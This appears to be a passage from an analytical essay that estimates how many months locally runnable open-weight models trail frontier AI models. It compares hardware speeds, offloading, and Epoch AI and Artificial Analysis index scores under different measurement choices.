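| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | The same server | KTransformers | 22 |
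| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | The same server | Wang and colleagues' own | 28 |

Witt's RTX 3090 result is surprisingly low. Even two channels of the test machine's system memory would supply 51 GB a second, enough for about 19 tokens a second, so something other than bandwidth probably limited the speed. Witt doesn't give the processor or memory for the RTX 5090 test, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the card.

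Software can matter as much as hardware. In *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) modified llama.cpp to choose in finer detail what goes in VRAM and to move weights while the chips are computing. On a desktop with an RTX 4090, a Core i7-11700 and 64 GB of DDR4, the modified version generated output up to 3.1 times as fast as ordinary llama.cpp. Their laptop slowed down during long answers as it heated up, so a test with short answers can overstate a laptop's speed on longer ones.

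The DeepSeek results don't apply to a home computer. The server's 24 memory channels provide 1,228 GB a second of bandwidth, nearly 14 times as much as the desktop in the calculation above. Wang and colleagues expect output speed to fall roughly in proportion to bandwidth, so the desktop, at 90 GB a second, would produce 2 or 3 tokens a second. The 4-bit model also needs 404 GB of memory.

A second card helps only if the software uses it. In *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026), KTransformers produced output no faster with extra cards, and even slowed down, because it kept the same experts on the processor. The paper's own software could instead fetch missing experts to the cards, and its speed rose from 4 tokens a second on one card to 86 on eight.

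### Reading long prompts

Before answering, a model processes many prompt tokens at once. Each expert's weights are used for many tokens, so calculation speed matters more than memory bandwidth. Graphics cards are much better at processing prompts than ordinary processors.

KTransformers speeds up prompt reading with Intel's AMX instructions, which consumer processors generally lack, and Liu, Li and colleagues found that it read prompts slowly on their machines. Wang and colleagues reported that even with AMX, it took about 20 seconds to read 8,000 tokens with a large DeepSeek model, and they estimated 100 seconds for 32,000. Wang and colleagues' own software, which streams the experts through the card while it calculates, read 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds on one RTX 5090 and 45,000 on two.

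This delay occurs repeatedly when a model runs as an agent, because every file or tool result is new text to read. If an agent makes 150 tool calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, reading them all takes about 10 minutes at the 246 tokens a second that Witt measured on the RTX 3090, compared with under three minutes at the RTX 4080's 969.

This assumes that the software keeps the KV cache between calls. If it had to reprocess the whole conversation on each call, the agent's prompts would total 11.3 million tokens, which would take nearly 13 hours to process on the RTX 3090 and over three hours on the RTX 4080. A speed test with a short prompt would not show this delay.

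### Choosing a speed rule

The loosest definition of a local model has no minimum speed. Unsloth advises gpt-oss users to have combined VRAM and RAM larger than the model file, but adds that llama.cpp can also run a model from disk, more slowly. By that definition, even Kimi K2, with its trillion parameters, could count as local on a computer with a large enough disk.

A minimum speed excludes such cases, but there is no agreed value. A series of laptop comparisons on Hugging Face uses 5 tokens a second. Wang and colleagues aim for 20, which they describe as a common baseline for cloud services. At 10 tokens a second, one million output tokens take about 28 hours.

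The third option is a time limit per task:

time = prompt tokens / reading speed + output tokens / output speed.

The table applies this to gpt-oss-120b on a hypothetical task with 50,000 prompt tokens and 20,000 output tokens. It uses the speeds from Witt's longest prompts and includes Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer whose processor and graphics chip share memory.

| Machine | Output tokens a second | Time for one million output tokens | Time for the task | Meets a floor of 5 | Meets a floor of 20 | Finishes within an hour |
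|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 1.4 | 8 days | 4 hours | No | No | No |
| RTX 5090 | 8.1 | 34 hours | 43 minutes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RTX 4080 | 12.5 | 22 hours | 28 minutes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DGX Spark | 41 | 7 hours | 9 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These times are probably too short, since both speeds tend to drop as the text gets longer. But they show that whether gpt-oss-120b counts as local on a 24 GB card can depend as much on a person's set-up as on the card.

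A minimum speed also doesn't account for how many tokens a model generates. A reasoning model that generates 100,000 tokens at 30 tokens per second takes 56 minutes, while one that generates 20,000 at 10 tokens per second takes 33. A minimum of 20 tokens per second would admit only the first model, even though the second finishes sooner.

I expect a time limit to work best for agents, because an evaluator can count unfinished tasks as failures. Slowness then lowers the score, and the evaluator can calculate the lag from that score in the usual way. However, every model has to run on the actual hardware. A minimum speed is easier to apply to published scores, but the evaluator should name the machine, program and text length it assumes.

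### Computers with shared memory

Computers with shared memory can run models much larger than any gaming card's VRAM without offloading. On the DGX Spark, gpt-oss-120b generated 41 tokens a second in the test that included the RTX 4080. A user running different software reported 52 in the forum post *Inference best results on Spark*. On a computer with AMD's Strix Halo chip, the model generated 47. All three speeds are at least three times the RTX 4080's with offloading, though the RTX 4080 processed prompts almost as fast.

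Apple's laptops work the same way. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, looks for the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro at each of five dates. The model had to fit in 128 GB and produce at least 5 tokens a second. The scores come from version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Date | Model | Precision | Index score |
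|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 4-bit | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 4-bit | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 4-bit | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Released in 4-bit | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Mix of about 2-bit and 8-bit | 47 |

The maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, while bandwidth rose from 400 to 614 GB a second. The gain of 37 points in 24 months therefore came almost entirely from better models and smaller files. The article also describes this gain as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but doubling makes little sense for an index with an arbitrary scale.

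The scores come from full-precision models on hosted servers. The article estimates that a dense model loses 1 to 3 points at 4-bit precision, and that DeepSeek V4 Flash loses slightly more. At full precision, DeepSeek V4 Flash's 284 billion parameters wouldn't fit on the laptop.

The March 2025 entry also looks wrong, because Qwen 2.5 72B still fitted on the laptop and scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, also came out that month. It scored 48 in Epoch AI's data, which uses an older version of the index, compared with 26 for Qwen2.5 32B. The jump to gpt-oss-120b is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the series, and some of it reflects the arrival of reasoning models, although the article credits the jump to sparse design.

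The series provides a check on the bandwidth formula. On an M4 Max with 546 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the formula gives a maximum of about 14 tokens a second for a dense 70B model that reads 40 GB per token, and the article reports 8 to 12. For the sparse gpt-oss-120b, the formula gives a maximum of nearly 200, but the article reports 40 to 60. The formula overestimates the speed of sparse models because fixed delays in each layer take up a larger share of the time when a model reads less data per token.

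I wouldn't put a MacBook Pro in the same class as one or two consumer graphics cards, even though it is also a consumer product. It has as much memory as four RTX 5090s, so including it would make the local record jump for reasons unrelated to progress on cards. It belongs in a separate series, or in a class defined by price.

### Would offloading shorten the lag?

In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that accepting the drawbacks of offloading or more extreme quantization "would likely reduce the calculated gap modestly". It also acknowledged that its VRAM rule is biased against sparse models.

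The MacBook article's scores for May 2026 support Epoch's guess for the largest gaming cards. Qwen 3.6 27B, whose 4-bit file fits on a 24 GB card, scored 46. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose file is 81 GB, scored one point more. If the frontier gained points about as fast as the MacBook series, one point would equal less than a month of frontier progress. DeepSeek's heavier quantization could easily cancel that lead.

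The bias against sparse models had little effect on the record that month, because the best small model was dense. Of the sparse models, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 43 and gpt-oss-120b, which had led the laptop series seven months earlier, scored 33. The effect may have been larger in October 2025, but the article gives no score for a single-card model at that date. It could also grow if a sparse model of 100 to 300 billion parameters scores well above the small ones.

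Offloading matters much more for smaller cards. By Epoch's formula, a 16 GB card holds about 13 billion parameters. At the end of July 2025, the best model of that size in Epoch's data scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level the frontier had passed 10.5 months earlier with o1-mini. Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which is too big for the card, scored 53, putting it 5.9 months behind the frontier. It has only about 3 billion active parameters, like the model that runs at 35 to 40 tokens a second on Sagrista Selles's laptop. Allowing offloading would therefore have cut the lag for a 16 GB card by more than four months, at a speed most people would accept.

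## One 2026 model measured under different definitions

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, on 25 February 2026. In its September 2026 data, Epoch AI gives an ECI of 144.0 to the version that Alibaba hosts. That was the highest score on the model's release date for any model within Epoch's 40-billion-parameter limit, so its lag on the ECI was also the local lag.

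The first model of any kind with a higher score was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6), which Epoch dates to 31 March 2025, so the lag is 10.9 months. The table starts from this figure and changes one choice at a time. All the scores come from the September data because the May edition has no ECI for gpt-oss-20b, the model used for the 24 GB rule.

| Choice changed | Model measured (ECI) | Frontier reference | Lag in months |
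|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (144.0) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 10.9 |
| Scores within one point count as equal | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | o3, April 2025 | 10.3 |
| Gap in points, converted at 14 points a year | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 10.5 |
| Line fitted to the frontier | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | The line in early March 2025 | 11.8 |
| Measured on 13 April 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 12.4 |
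| Frontier models dated by announcement | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | o3, December 2024 | 14.2 |
| Anthropic's models only | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 6.7 |
| One 24 GB card | gpt-oss-20b (136.8) | o1, December 2024 | 14.3 |
| No size limit | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 |

### The comparison rule

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Qwen by 0.7 points, much less than the uncertainty in either score. If we treat scores within one point as equal, as Epoch did when it compared Chinese and American models, the first model ahead of Qwen is OpenAI's o3 (147.1). It came out 16 days after Gemini, so the lag hardly changes. OpenAI's o4-mini (146.4), released the same day as o3, would give the same result.

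A drop of 1.3 points would matter more. It would make o1, at 142.7, the match and raise the lag to 14.3 months, because no frontier record falls between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 4-bit version that people run at home probably scores a little lower than the hosted one, but perhaps by less than 1.3 points. On the easier test in the earlier worked example, a loss of two percentage points corresponded to 0.8 points of ability.

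The 5% rule, which counts Qwen as level with any frontier model that isn't significantly better, would give a shorter lag. Qwen's 90% interval runs from 140.9 to 146.0 and overlaps most of Gemini's. It overlaps the bottom of o3's, which starts at 145.3, so Qwen might count as level with o3 too. But Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150, four points above the top of Qwen's interval, so GPT-5 is significantly better. The rule therefore gives at least 6.6 months, the time since GPT-5 came out, and almost certainly no more than 10.3. Calculating a single figure would require the individual bootstrap samples.

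Qwen's interval in the May data is much wider, from 141.0 to 151.4, and GPT-5's runs from 146.4 to 157.6. Much of the uncertainty was probably shared, with samples that raised Qwen's score tending to raise GPT-5's too. Epoch AI's sample-by-sample comparison cancels out most of this shared uncertainty. Comparing the top of Qwen's interval with other models' central scores doesn't, and would put Qwen ahead of GPT-5 and only 3.3 months behind the frontier.

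Measuring the gap in points gives almost the same lag as matching models. GPT-5.3 Codex held the frontier record on 25 February 2026 with a score of 156.2, about 12.3 points above Qwen. That gap is 10.5 months at 14 points a year, or 9.8 months at 15. Epoch's fitted frontier line passed Qwen's score in early March 2025, which gives a lag of 11.8 months. The three methods give similar results because the frontier rose fairly steadily over this period.

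The gap in points also gives a rough idea of what the lag means in practice. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If this still held, a model 12.3 points ahead would handle tasks more than five times as long. But Epoch AI based the relationship on 2025 models, and it may not hold for small open ones.

### Dates and developers

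If we date frontier models by announcement, o3's date moves back to December 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lag grows to 14.2 months.

The day we measure Qwen matters less. Its lag had grown from 10.9 to 12.4 months by 13 April 2026, only because time had passed. The next day, Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which took the local record from it.

Restricting the frontier to Anthropic's models shortens the lag to 6.7 months, because Anthropic first passed Qwen's score with Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. With OpenAI's models alone, the matching model is o3 and the lag is 10.3 months. The same local model could therefore have a lag more than three months longer for a ChatGPT subscriber than for a Claude subscriber.

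### The hardware rule

Under Epoch's allowances, Qwen needs about 26 GiB: 17.6 GiB for its weights at 4 bits, 6.6 GiB for the KV cache and 2 GiB for overhead. It fits on a 32 GB card, which Epoch counts as 29.8 GiB, but not on a 24 GB card, counted as 22.4 GiB.

Qwen3.5 fails on the smaller card mainly because of the cache. If it has the same attention design as Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, the cache for 8,000 tokens needs less than 0.1 GiB and the total falls below 20 GiB. But if its 4-bit file is as large as Qwen 3.6's, it would barely fit even on a card with a full 24 GiB. These small differences determine whether the owner of an RTX 4090 is 10.9 or 14.3 months behind the frontier.

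The longer figure comes from gpt-oss-20b, the highest-scoring model in the September data that passes the 24 GB rule. It had been out for more than six months by then. When it was released in August 2025, it was 7.6 months behind o1, and the rest of its lag accumulated while no better model of that size entered the data.

This result is fragile. OpenAI's o1-mini scored only 0.2 points below gpt-oss-20b, whose interval runs from 127.5 to 139.4. If gpt-oss-20b had scored slightly below o1-mini, the lag would have been 17.4 months.

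Missing scores can have just as large an effect. Epoch gives a model an ECI only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. Without a score for gpt-oss-20b, an analyst using the May edition might have had to use a weaker model such as Mistral's Magistral Small, which scored 133.2 there and was also 17.4 months behind. Adding the missing score would then have cut the measured lag by three months, even though no new model had become available to run.

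Adding a second card of the same size shortens the lag only for someone with a 24 GB card. Two 24 GB cards can hold Qwen, which brings the lag back to 10.9 months. Two 32 GB cards could hold a model with up to 97 billion parameters, but no open-weight model in the data with between 40 and 97 billion parameters had scored higher than Qwen by that date.

Without a size limit, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2. It was 6.6 months behind GPT-5, the first model to score higher. Limiting the comparison to one 32 GB card therefore added just over four months to the lag.

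### Mixing editions of the data

Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and test results, so a model's ECI can change even if its own results don't.

| Model | ECI in May 2026 | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 144.9 | 144.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 145.1 | 144.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.7 | 144.4 |
| o3 | 147.3 | 147.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 148.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.6 |

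Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead of Qwen in both editions. But if we compare Qwen's May score with Gemini's September score, Qwen appears to be ahead, so o3 replaces Gemini as the match and the lag drops from 10.9 to 10.3 months. The error is small here only because Gemini and o3 were released so close together.

Even without mixing, the edition can change the result. In May, Claude Opus 4.1 was just below Qwen, so the first Anthropic model above Qwen was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. This made Qwen's lag behind Anthropic's models 4.9 months instead of 6.7.

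The lag calculated from the gap in points changes less. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the frontier by 11.7 points over Qwen, equivalent to 10.1 months. By September, Gemini's score had fallen two points and GPT-5.3 Codex had replaced it as the record-holder for that date, so the gap was equivalent to 10.5 months.

### A newer model on the Artificial Analysis index

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, narrowly meets Epoch's 24 GB rule. On 17 August, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

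Luna is a poor reference because it wasn't the first closed model to reach this level. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released on 5 March. Luna came out on 9 July 2026, so matching Qwen to it would suggest a lag of just over a month.

Qwen3.8 27B scored one point less than GLM-5.2 in the version of the index that Willison quoted. If GPT-5.4 still scored at least as high as GLM-5.2 in that version, it was also ahead of Qwen, and the local model was at least 5.4 months behind on 17 August. The lag could be longer, because an earlier closed model may have reached Qwen's score.

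This estimate uses GLM-5.2 to connect two sets of scores that aren't directly comparable. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51, while Willison's comparison implies 53. Comparing the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's 52 with The Decoder's 51 would put it ahead of GLM-5.2, but it was a point behind in Willison's comparison.

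Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the same model a score of 20 on version 5.0.2, the next major version of the index. Version 4.1.1 included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but version 5.0.2 drops the first and uses a variant of the second called HLE-Diamond, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of models with their index scores, stores the date of each data pull and checks the index version before updating a score.

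To measure a lag on version 5.0.2, we would need scores for older frontier models on that version. Scores for older local models may also be missing. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* has no version 5.0.2 score for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, so we can't use this version to measure how much the local record improved from that model to Qwen3.8 27B.

The score of 20 also depends on the reasoning setting:

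| Reasoning setting | Score on version 5.0.2 | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 20 | 28.8 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| None | 10 | 13.3 |

These times come from hosted models generating about 56 to 68 tokens a second. At 45 tokens a second on a home computer, a task at the highest setting would take about 41 minutes. Turning reasoning off to save time would halve the model's score, and its lag would have to be measured from that lower score.

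The choice of index may matter even more. Epoch's September data has no ECI score for Qwen3.8 27B, but if the model were also just below GLM-5.2 on that index, its match would be Gemini 3 Pro and it would have been 8.9 months behind on 17 August. The minimum from the Artificial Analysis index is 5.4 months.

### An agentic test

Vals AI's *Qwen 3.6 27B* (2026) provides independent scores on agentic work for a model that fits on a 24 GB card. The model ranked 22nd of 46 on Vals AI's overall index and eighth of the 18 open-weight models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model completes tasks through a computer's command line, it scored within the margin of error of Alibaba's much larger Qwen 3.6 Plus.

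Qwen 3.6 Plus came out on 31 March 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B* dates the local model to 22 April, so it was about three weeks behind the larger Plus model. To measure its lag behind the frontier, we'd need to know when a frontier model first reached the same Terminal-Bench score under Vals AI's settings.

The ECI can serve as a very rough substitute. Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 149.4, and the first frontier model to score higher was GPT-5, which came out 8.5 months before Qwen 3.6 27B. Using this gap assumes that the two Qwen models are equally good and that a general index reflects performance on terminal tasks. The first assumption is weak because two models can tie within the margin of error and still be months apart in capability.

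GDPval-AA, a test of work-related tasks, would suit a full comparison, since Artificial Analysis lists each model's rating beside its release date. But the amount of text might be a problem for local models. According to The Decoder, Qwen3.8 Max, which is far too large for a gaming card, gained 468 rating points over its predecessor while taking 64 steps per task instead of 14. Its input grew 15-fold, because the test resends the whole conversation at each step. If a home computer had to reprocess all of that text, a one-hour time limit could remove much of such a gain.

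### Which choices moved the result most

For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the choices rank as follows:

1. Removing the size limit or comparing only with Anthropic's models shortened the lag by just over four months.
2. Requiring a 24 GB card or using announcement dates lengthened it by a little over three.
3. Measuring on the last day of the model's record lengthened it by a month and a half.
4. Using the fitted frontier line lengthened it by about a month.
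5. Treating near-equal scores as ties or converting the gap in points shortened it by about half a month.

The 5% rule could shorten the lag by as little as half a month or by more than four months, so it has no fixed place in this ranking.

The effects can't be added together. Switching to a 24 GB card or to announcement dates adds more than three months, but doing both adds less than four, for a lag of 14.7 months, because both changes move the match back to December 2024. Removing the size limit and comparing only with Anthropic's models gives 3.1 months, the time between Claude Opus 4.5 and the same day in February.

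The size of each effect also depends on the model. Qwen3.8 27B passes both the 24 GB and 32 GB rules, so switching between them wouldn't change its lag. Using announcement dates instead of release dates makes no difference for Kimi K2.5, because OpenAI announced and released GPT-5 on the same day.

The small effect of the rule for ties is the result least likely to hold for other models. The rule made little difference to Qwen3.5 because the next frontier record came 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GLM-5.1, which was almost level with GPT-5 in the May data, the rule would have cut the lag by more than three months.
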